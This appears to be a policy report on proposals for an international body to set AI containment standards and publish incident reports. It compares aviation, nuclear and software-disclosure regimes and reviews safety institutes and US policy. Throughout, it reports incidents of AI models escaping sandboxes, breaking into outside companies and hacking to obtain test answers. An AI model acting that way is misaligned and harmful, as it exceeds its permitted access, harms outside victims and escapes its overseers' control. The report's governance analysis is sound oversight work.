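*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls for incident reports that serve both learning and accountability, but these aims can conflict. A developer's frank account of a break-in helps other developers, but may also help someone sue the developer that reported it. Researchers learn most from details that embarrass the reporting company, such as OpenAI's failure to pass on the warning signs its staff saw in May. If such details lead to fines or lawsuits, other companies may report less or search less hard for incidents. But if the reports stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company fixed anything or whether the body reading the reports is doing its job.

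Secrecy also has a security purpose, because an account of how a model escaped a sandbox can help an attacker until everyone who uses the same software has patched it. That justifies delaying publication but not permanent secrecy.

Aviation, nuclear power and software security have dealt with these conflicts for decades.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | A UN agency, ICAO | An intergovernmental agency, the IAEA | Standards organisations, companies and researchers |
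| Whether they bind | Through national law, and countries can declare differences | Through national law | Mostly not |
| Who reports | The country investigating an accident; in the US, individuals can also report confidentially | National officials, voluntarily | Anyone who finds a flaw |
| What the public sees | A final accident report, if possible within 12 months | Severity ratings; general lessons, years later | The flaw, usually after a repair or a deadline |

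### Aviation keeps blame out of the investigation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, and its standards cover how countries investigate accidents. ICAO describes itself as "not a global regulator", because it cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route, and national rules take precedence over its standards. A country that departs from a standard should notify ICAO of the "difference". The Council of the EU allowed for this procedure when it prepared its position on new accident rules in 2026.

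The rules for investigating aviation accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happened normally investigates it, through an independent authority. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do so in their own proceedings.

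Annex 13 also sets deadlines for reports. The investigating country has 30 days to send ICAO a preliminary report, which it may keep confidential, according to an ICAO fact sheet. If a matter directly affects safety, the report must go out as soon as the information is available, according to *Publication of Final Reports*, a joint paper by the air traffic controllers' federation (IFATCA) and six other aviation groups. The final report should be public within 12 months if possible. If it is late, the country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026).

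Countries often fall short of these rules. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), examined investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that countries had completed only 63% of accident reports as the convention requires. The share ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa. Most of these accidents were publicly known, whereas many AI incidents are visible only to the developer, so an AI incident registry would probably do worse unless it had some way to press for reports.

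In March 2026, ICAO amended Annex 13 because countries had ended some investigations early or transferred them to other organisations, so final reports came late or never. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest could delegate the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. The amendment applies from November 2028 and makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence.

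AI has no equivalent of Annex 13, the international standards for investigating aircraft accidents. OpenAI could negotiate limits on METR and Redwood Research's investigation, but an airline could not do that with an accident investigator following Annex 13.

### Confidential reports from individuals

The United States uses the Aviation Safety Reporting System to learn from aviation mistakes that don't cause accidents. It created the system after a 1974 crash revealed how little information people in aviation were sharing, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake, including their own.

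The reports go to the space agency NASA, not to the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, normally without keeping a copy, removes other identifying details, and publishes findings from the reports. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes on reports about crimes or accidents with the names included.

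If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

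This arrangement seems to produce reports. The flight-training site Boldmethod puts the total at more than 1.5 million, and AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver. The FAA also says NASA has never breached confidentiality. It is much harder to show that the reports made flying safer. According to IATA, the rate of fatal accidents fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025, but aircraft and training may also have improved over that period.

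The proposed body could not simply copy this system, for two reasons. First, removing names hides one pilot among many thousands, but it would not hide an AI developer, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Anyone who read about an unreleased model that broke into another company to find the answers to a hacking test would know that the developer was OpenAI. Second, the FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them. The proposed body would impose none, so governments would have to offer the protection themselves, and a waiver from one government would not prevent lawsuits elsewhere. An EU waiver, for example, would not block a lawsuit in Alabama.

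A confidential channel would suit individual employees better. With one, an engineer at OpenAI who saw agents online in late May, or a contractor at Irregular who found an open connection, could have told someone outside the company. The company would still have a duty to report under its own name.

### Nuclear power has one system for the public and another for experts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has authority under its statute to set safety standards. The standards bind a power plant's operator when a national regulator adopts them.

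Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how severe an event was. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the European Nuclear Society. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls levels 1 to 3 incidents and levels 4 to 7 accidents. Officials consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radiation in, and the loss of backup protection, so an event that hurt nobody can still receive a rating. A scale for AI containment failures would also need to rate such events.

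According to the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), a national officer enters an event on a restricted website, and the rating form then appears automatically on a public one. Officials can issue a provisional rating without waiting for a full investigation and correct it later.

The scale's weakness is that a country can choose not to use it. According to the IAEA's *The INES Scale*, each state decides "whether, when and how" to communicate an event's significance, and the ratings are not a formal reporting system. The United States has committed to sending ratings to the agency for events at level 2 or above and for any others that attract international interest.

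The detailed reports go into a separate database, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The IAEA runs it with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), and 37 countries took part in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. A national co-ordinator decides which events would interest other countries. If the information is urgent, a short preliminary report can go out within a month of the event, and a main report follows with causes, corrective actions and lessons. The database is password-protected and open only to approved users.

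NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2020) defends the restriction as a way to encourage openness among nuclear specialists. This is plausible, but the agencies do not compare their system with a public one. The number of reports does not show whether the restriction works, either. Countries filed 231 reports in 1985 and about 80 a year more recently, which could mean that reactors became safer or that officials reported less. The agencies warn against using the number of reports to measure safety. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, a textbook excerpt, adds that a country's share of the reports often does not match its share of the plants.

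The content of the reports is better evidence, and it is mixed. The agencies credit the system with many improvements to equipment, procedures and training. But some of the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 described events similar to earlier ones, and the agencies concluded that plants had not always applied the lessons effectively. One recurring problem was poor oversight of contractors, which was also a problem in the Irregular cases. The same failure could therefore recur even after a registry has spread a warning, unless somebody checks what each developer did about it.

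The NEA and IAEA publish general lessons and a few selected events from this database, but their volume on 2015–2017 did not appear until 2020. A reactor runs for decades, so a lesson from five years ago may still apply to it. AI developers replace their models far more quickly, so a report published five years after an incident would have little practical use.

### Software security uses deadlines

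A researcher who publishes a software flaw before it is repaired helps attackers, but one who tells only the vendor may wait forever for a repair. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a repair, and then they publish the flaw.

Reporting flaws privately to vendors works because there is a deadline. Google's security research team, Project Zero, became known for giving vendors 90 days to repair a flaw. If no repair was ready by then, the team would normally publish anyway, so a vendor could not keep a flaw secret by doing nothing. A credible deadline carries the risk that attackers will exploit a flaw published before it is repaired.

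Published software flaws usually receive a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The nonprofit MITRE has run the list since 1999 with US government funding, and authorises other organisations, including many software companies, to assign numbers. They can reserve a number before publishing any details, so that everyone working on the repair can refer to the flaw by the same number. The public entry stays almost empty until disclosure.

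Software companies use the CVE list because their customers and security tools identify flaws by its numbers, though no law generally requires them to. Governments can also give the list legal force. In 2021, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to fix certain flaws, identified by CVE number, by set dates. The list is vulnerable because it depends on one government, which came within about a day of letting MITRE's funding lapse in April 2025. An AI registry should have more than one source of funding.

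The list has hundreds of thousands of entries, so people do report flaws. Whether publication makes users safer depends on how quickly they install the repair. Attackers also read the entries and can study a repair to find the flaw it fixed, so organisations that update slowly may be worse off for a while.

Software security is the closest of the three fields to AI containment, but only for part of the problem. The flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their sandbox was an ordinary software flaw that a vendor could patch. Nobody can issue a similar patch for model behaviour such as attacking a real company. The part of a report that covers such behaviour needs a fixed publication date, because it might never be published if it had to wait for the developer to correct the behaviour.

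### Certifying countries instead of companies

A body that cannot enforce its own standards can still get them followed if someone else makes compliance a condition of something valuable. For example, airlines that fly to the United States must meet ICAO's safety standards, and the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* checks whether the aviation authorities in their home countries can enforce those standards. The program does not assess individual airlines.

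The penalty for failing the FAA's safety assessment is moderate. When Costa Rica failed, its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. That gave the government a reason to improve without stranding passengers. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites as evidence of success that 90% of rated countries meet ICAO's standards. The figure is encouraging, but it does not show how many would have met them without the program.

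Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a similar arrangement for AI. Their scheme has four steps:

1. A group of countries founds an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation certifies countries whose laws and regulators are good enough.
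4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

The founders could make the fourth step a condition of certification. Countries often hesitate to punish a violation because each would rather another country bore the cost. Under this rule, the trade restrictions would already be in national law, so a government would have to act to stop enforcing them. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could weaken or end it. They also cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties tied to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.

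The best feature of this scheme for the containment proposal is that the organisation would assess how a country supervises its laboratories. Its standards could cover tests of unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may exempt. Each government would inspect its own companies, so the international staff would see fewer trade secrets. Countries without the staff for inspections could ask the organisation to do them.

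The scheme is weakest at the border, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, whereas an inspector can stop an aircraft on the runway. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Chips are a better place to start because they are physical, but withholding them puts no pressure on a country that makes its own or already has enough.

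The politics would also be harder than in aviation. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree on aviation and nuclear safeguards, while their interests in AI partly diverge. A country that is home to the leading companies might also be lenient with them, and certification would detect this only if assessors examined the regulator's behavior as well as its laws. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives an average score of only 69% for national safety oversight in 2025 and lists the failure to resolve known safety problems among the main weaknesses.

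Certifying companies would probably be quicker, and aviation does that too. IATA audits airlines, and those on its audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the others. Careful airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so the audit may not account for the whole difference. Still, a few large customers or insurers could require AI developers to pass a containment audit next year, well before governments could agree on a treaty.

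### Where the comparisons fail

Regulators license aircraft and reactors, and know how many there are. IATA can calculate an accident rate for 2025 by dividing 51 accidents by 38.7 million flights, but ICAO counted 85 accidents that year. IATA counts non-fatal accidents only if the damage exceeds a certain level, while ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights. If two organisations' counts of aircraft accidents can differ that much, a registry that lets each developer define "containment failure" will produce totals that nobody can compare.

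Nobody has a comparable count of AI models in use. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and run it in private, and using a model takes much less computing power than training it. Trager and colleagues propose that governments license large data centres. Licensing would help governments find the companies that train the leading models, but it would not help much in finding a small group running a downloaded copy.

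The comparison is better than it first appears for the developers that the scientists' letter mostly concerns, because they can count their own test runs. The proposed body could therefore calculate a failure rate for each developer's tests, though never for all the AI in the world.

A bigger difference is that an airline cannot hide a crash, so an investigation starts whether or not the airline wants one. The victim of an AI break-in may not notice it, so investigators often depend on the developer to report it. This makes protection for honest reporters more valuable, and penalties for concealment more necessary, than in aviation.

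### What could "eventually made public" mean?

The letter sets no length for the delay, so the timetable below is an illustration. It uses the 30-day, 90-day and 12-month periods from aviation and software, but adds quicker early notices and more frequent summaries because models change quickly. The timetable starts when any employee or contractor has good reason to suspect a containment failure.

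| Illustrative deadline | What happens | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | The developer or tester sends a short private notice to the body, known victims and anyone using the same faulty environment | Urgent safety information in aviation |
| 1 week | The body publishes a numbered entry with the date and a provisional severity rating, but no technical details | Provisional INES ratings and reserved CVE numbers |
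| 30 days | The developer sends the body a preliminary report, which may be confidential | Annex 13 |
| 90 days | The developer publishes what the model did and how it got out, leaving out any flaw that attackers could still use | Software disclosure deadlines |
| 12 months | The investigators publish a final report, or a statement of what is missing and why | Annex 13 |
| Every 6 months | The body publishes totals and lessons from near misses, without names | The US aviation system and the nuclear summaries |

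The one-week entry should name the developer if its model affected anyone outside the company. Otherwise, the name could wait until the 90-day report. Similarly, aviation accidents become public, while smaller mistakes can stay confidential. Naming companies within a week would make some of them more reluctant to report, so governments would need to offer an incentive, such as a lower penalty for a prompt and complete report. Companies that concealed an incident or deliberately broke the rules should not qualify.

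Developers will sometimes have good reasons to delay publishing a report, such as an unrepaired flaw or a police investigation. The body, not the developer, should approve each extension and set its end date, because a developer could otherwise keep a report secret indefinitely by leaving repairs unfinished. The public entry should show that an extension exists.

This timetable would have made some of this year's incidents public much sooner. Irregular says it told the labs about its open connection in late July, so the public would have learned of Google's break-ins in early August, about six weeks before Google confirmed them. OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August, so an entry would have appeared by 19 August, five weeks before the Australian prime minister spoke about it. The entry most relevant to the attack on Hugging Face would have appeared in early June, when other developers,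 and perhaps OpenAI's own managers, could have read that an unnamed company's agents had got online without permission.

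## Could an existing safety institute do the job?

New international organisations take years to found. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Existing institutions could start sooner. Several already do part of the proposed body's work, but none sets containment standards and also receives and publishes reports of failures.

Most of the candidates are safety institutes, which are government organisations that study and test advanced AI. The table also includes the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together.

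| Institution | Mandate | Legal powers over developers | Access to models | Money or staff | Role in incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research that helps governments understand AI risks | None | Voluntary, often before release | Roughly $80 million a year | No formal role |
| CAISSI | Model tests, voluntary standards, contact with industry | None | Voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | None in its published mandate |
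| EU AI Office | Supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can demand documents and access, and restrict a model; the Commission can fine | Compulsory for models on the EU market | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Receives reports of serious incidents |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research on the risks of advanced AI | None | By agreement | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None |
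| The institutes' international network | Shared methods for testing AI | None | Only through its members | Relies on its members | None |
| ISO and IEC | International standards, agreed by consensus | None, though laws and contracts can require their standards | None | Members' fees and sales of standards | None |

The American budget figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News that puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. The AISI figure follows from that comparison.

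### What the institutes already have

AISI has the most relevant expertise. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years. A containment standard would need the kinds of tests AISI has already developed for sandboxes and monitors.

The registry would also benefit from technical staff, because a registrar who cannot run the model has to accept the developer's explanation of what went wrong. AISI can test the same model in a simulation and measure how often it oversteps.

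The institutes also have working relationships with the companies. AISI has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An engineer with a problem would probably first call people she had already worked with, not a new office in Geneva.

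Those connections might also deter some developers from reporting failures. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings feed into daily work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Sharing research findings this way is useful, but a company reporting its own failure would want written limits on who sees the report.

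The institutes have cooperated since 2024 through a network first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice document, which the members completed in July for outside organisations that test AI. The document covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best, keep logs and find errors.

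Ten members, including the United States, can agree on a technical text, but it took them more than eighteen months on a fairly uncontroversial subject. AISI's account of the document, published on 23 July, does not mention containment. Two days later, AISI's own agents began acting against real people.

The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, and containment would fit well in it. One member, the Canadian institute, has argued that evaluators should be as open as they can about a test's purpose and method, but withhold material such as hacking datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. The registry could use much the same rule to decide what to leave out of published reports.

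### Access that governments can withdraw

AISI has access to unreleased models only because developers allow it, and in September it became clear that the US government could stop developers from giving that access. Stan (2026), drawing on coverage by Politico and Bloomberg, reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said it was meant to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models.

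Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to certain American organisations. Earlier in the year, the US government went further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, two days before the scientists published their letter, The Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's December work on monitoring drew on tests of unreleased models, so at least some access has resumed, but nothing prevents another reversal.

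Losing early access would damage the standards work more than the registry. An institute needs access to a stronger model to update its sandbox tests for it, while a registrar mostly needs logs and honest answers. But an incident report about an unreleased model reveals some of what the model can do. A government that asked companies to hold back a model while it secured its own systems could ask them to hold back the report for the same reason.

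A new international body would have this problem too, unless the United States joined it. US membership would at least give other countries an agreement to cite. AISI had only its good relations with the companies, which were not enough in September.

The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position, because it can require access to a model and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But those powers may not cover unreleased models, and a company under pressure from Washington could delay a model's European release or cancel it.

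The Office would be an awkward choice to run an international registry in any case, because it enforces the law of one jurisdiction and engineers would be sending frank accounts of mistakes to people who could recommend a fine.

### Could the American centre take the job?

Most of the developers concerned are American, which makes CAISI an obvious alternative. It has voluntary agreements with developers and is assigned to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. Washington would be unlikely to deny its own centre access.

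Other governments would have trouble treating CAISSI as neutral, though. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the center's duties. CAISSI is also supposed to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. A British or Korean company might reasonably hesitate to report its worst failures to CAISSI.

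Its independence at home is also in doubt. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reports. Critics worry that the centre might soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

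According to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, the centre does rigorous work but is too poorly funded and too weak to monitor the most advanced AI or respond to threats from it. The centre has also had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and the director before that served only days.

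CAISSI would be a poor choice to run the public incident registry, mainly because it has stopped publishing its own research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely AI systems perform no longer appeared.

CAISSI is better placed to help with standards. It still issues guidance, including the October practices on incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the US government's AI Action Plan gives NIST and CAISSI the job of working with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and incident response plans cover AI. This is close to half of the letter's request.

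The US government does not seem to have given CAISSI the separate job of receiving incident reports. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that companies must disclose security incidents involving their models. Its statement named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

### China, ISO and IEC

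China does not belong to the institutes' network, although Chinese developers make some of the strongest models that anyone can download. The institutes can test those models after release, as AISI and CAISSI did with Kimi K3, but the tests reveal only what a model can do, not what went wrong inside the company during development. Inviting China into the network might not change that. CAISSI's tasks include assessing the AI systems of US adversaries, and a Chinese company is unlikely to tell a network that includes CAISSI about a break-in.

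ISO and IEC do not have this gap, because their members are national standards organisations, and both China's and America's have a vote. Their standards are voluntary, but members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical rules on relevant international standards where these exist, and customers can write a standard into a contract.

ISO and IEC already work on AI through a joint committee, which produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Auditing firms, not ISO or IEC, certify companies against it. The standard deals mainly with management processes, so a company could hold a valid certificate and still have an open internet connection in its sandbox.

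The main objection to leaving containment to ISO and IEC is that they are slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone doubled every four months, which is consistent with AISI's findings, it would grow about 500-fold in that time (2⁹ = 512). The finished standard would then apply to models far more capable than the committee had in mind when it started.

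A sensible response is to give ISO and IEC only the parts that change slowly. They could define a containment failure and a near miss, say who is responsible for checking a connection, set how long to keep logs, and design a common report form. The institutes could publish the sandbox tests and detection targets separately and revise them with each new generation of models. China's government might not accept having a vote on the ISO and IEC standards but not on the institutes' tests and targets. The arrangement would suit AISI, which does not seek to mandate requirements.

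### An institute that reports on itself

AISI's own test in July produced one of the year's incidents. If AISI had kept the registry then, it would have reported the incident, decided whether it counted, and chosen when to publish.

Under the letter's wording, a registrar who wanted to protect AISI could have recorded nothing, on the grounds that no model had escaped. AISI published a detailed report within a week, which is a better record than some developers have. However, it took six days to tell OpenAI that one of the company's models was involved, and a registrar that had just missed a one-day deadline would struggle to enforce one against anybody else.

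AISI has also published research with Irregular, whose tests led to several of the year's break-ins, so as registrar it would have had to judge a research partner. It would have depended on the goodwill of the companies whose failures it published. A developer that disliked an entry could have stopped sharing its unreleased models, and AISI could not have prevented it.

The network could deal with some of this by having another institute handle any case involving a member's own tests. If AISI had an incident, the Canadian or Japanese institute would classify it and decide when to publish. ICAO's new guidance on accident investigation suggests something similar for countries with a conflict of interest. But the institutes work together closely, and the one judging a case this year might need a favour from the other next year. They also all depend on the same few developers for access, so passing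 a case to another institute would not remove that pressure.

It would be cleaner to have a registrar that tests no models. It could still ask an institute to reproduce a failure, choosing one with no connection to the case.

### One organisation or two?

The letter gives standards and incident reports to the same body, so the people who read about failures every week know where the rules are too loose and can change them without having to persuade another organisation. Developers would also deal with one office and one set of definitions.

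The disadvantage is that a report can show that the body's own standard failed. If a laboratory followed the standard and its model still got out, the body would have to announce that its advice was wrong, and its staff might prefer to find fault with how the laboratory applied the standard. In the 1970s, the US Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the transport department, partly because accident investigators may have to criticise the officials who write and enforce the rules.

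Separate organisations could also start at different times. An institute could publish a first containment standard while governments were still negotiating over the registry, and the standard would survive if the negotiations failed. ISO already separates some standards from their registers. For example, it publishes the standard for book numbers (ISBNs), while the International ISBN Agency runs the system. This precedent is limited because book numbers are not secret and do not need investigating.

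Splitting the work between two organisations also has drawbacks. They may come to define a containment failure differently, and the one that writes standards may not be able to see the confidential reports it needs. Perhaps neither will feel responsible for making sure that lessons lead to changes. US law partly addresses that last problem by giving the transport secretary 90 days to respond to each of the safety board's recommendations. The organisations writing containment standards could accept a similar deadline. Giving one organisation both jobs does not guarantee that people learn from reports either. The IAEA does both in nuclear power, and plants have still repeated known mistakes.

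A second distinction, between information sharing and incident reporting, may matter as much. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the first as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and the second as a formal notice to a designated authority. The registry proposed in the letter would do both, since it is meant for learning and accountability. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. By that test, reports for accountability should go to an authority that can penalise a company, such as the Commission or a state regulator, and reports for learning should go to a registrar without that power.

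Companies could file the same form with both the authority and the registrar. They would still worry that the authority might demand the registrar's fuller file, so governments would have to promise not to use it to punish them, as the FAA does with the pil

 reports that NASA collects.

Emergencies are the best argument for keeping some powers together at the national level. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that a single government agency receive the first notice, coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, and obtain the information it needs to investigate. This avoids losing time passing a file between offices. Neither the safety institutes nor ISO could do this, because they have no authority over a company that refuses to stop a run. An international registrar would also lack that authority unless governments granted it, so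 its main use during an incident would be to warn other developers and possible victims.

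## Are governments and companies moving towards such a body?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have offered to found the body that *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls for, and no major developer seems to have promised to report to one. Several governments and developers have taken or proposed steps that overlap with the letter's main elements, which are common standards, compulsory reports of containment failures, and eventual publication of those reports. Most of these steps include some version of common standards, but few would make reports compulsory, and almost none would make them public.

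### Few direct answers

Direct responses to the letter are scarce, and several statements the press reported alongside it predate it. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, defending the EU's existing law, but she said this four days before the letter came out. Yann LeCun's view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures doesn't address whether the world needs a new body.

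In September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a New York Times podcast that all of Geoffrey Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang also said that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity was "not grounded on science", as Constantin reports. Huang was not responding to the letter, which contains no such estimate. In the same interview, he said that AI labs that lack control should not ship their products, which is close to the scientists' advice to keep a model disconnected at first.

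One reason for the silence is that the letter does not specify who should found the body, so no particular government or company had to reply.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent American step came two weeks before the letter. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include all four developers whose models broke into outside organisations this year. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

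1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

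This would address some of what went wrong at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs in May but the information did not spread. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that had also gone to a committee of the board.

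The Accord is a partial step towards common standards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But they would be writing their own rules, whereas the scientists want governments and a wide range of experts involved. Irregular, the testing contractor in four of the year's seven main cases, has not signed it.

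On reporting and publication, the Accord falls well short of the letter. None of the four layers requires a company to tell a government, another developer or the public about an incident. A company could follow all four and still keep a break-in to itself, as Google did for about seven weeks.

The Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves room for Amodei's view, as it includes a statement that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

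In early August, the White House had already reached another voluntary agreement with the leading companies that lets the government review their most advanced models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot see which models it covers or what thresholds it sets. The agreement might still improve safety at the companies that have a copy, but foreign laboratories and testing contractors cannot adopt its standards without seeing them.

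In October, a White House task force told companies to disclose security incidents but named no penalties, so its statement is closer to a demand than a legal duty.

### Bills in Congress

On the day of the Accord, a bill for mandatory safety reviews failed in the Senate. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. A single objection is little evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner will keep trying.

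Cruz was open to some AI legislation. He chairs the Senate's commerce committee and had been negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, but the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when unpassed bills lapse. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026).

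There was no shortage of other proposals:

- PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a House bill of 25 June under which developers would have to report their models' dangerous capabilities.
- Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
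- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports.
- Anthropic had been privately circulating a bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

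Much of this debate is about whether a company may release a model, which is not the letter's main concern. A power to block releases would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased prototype from taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. The House bill comes closer because it would require reports, but these would cover capabilities, not failures. A developer could report that its model is good at hacking without reporting that the model had hacked someone.

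Federal legislation could even reduce the number of compulsory reports. The main US laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents are state laws such as California's, and both the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would override at least some state laws. Anthropic has said its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If Congress cancelled the states' reporting rules without replacing them, the country would be further from what the scientists want.

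In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed. The coalition also wants the government, not the companies, to write binding standards, and it wants independent audits to be mandatory. It complains that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The scientists' registry would address this lack of transparency, though the coalition doesn't propose a registry.

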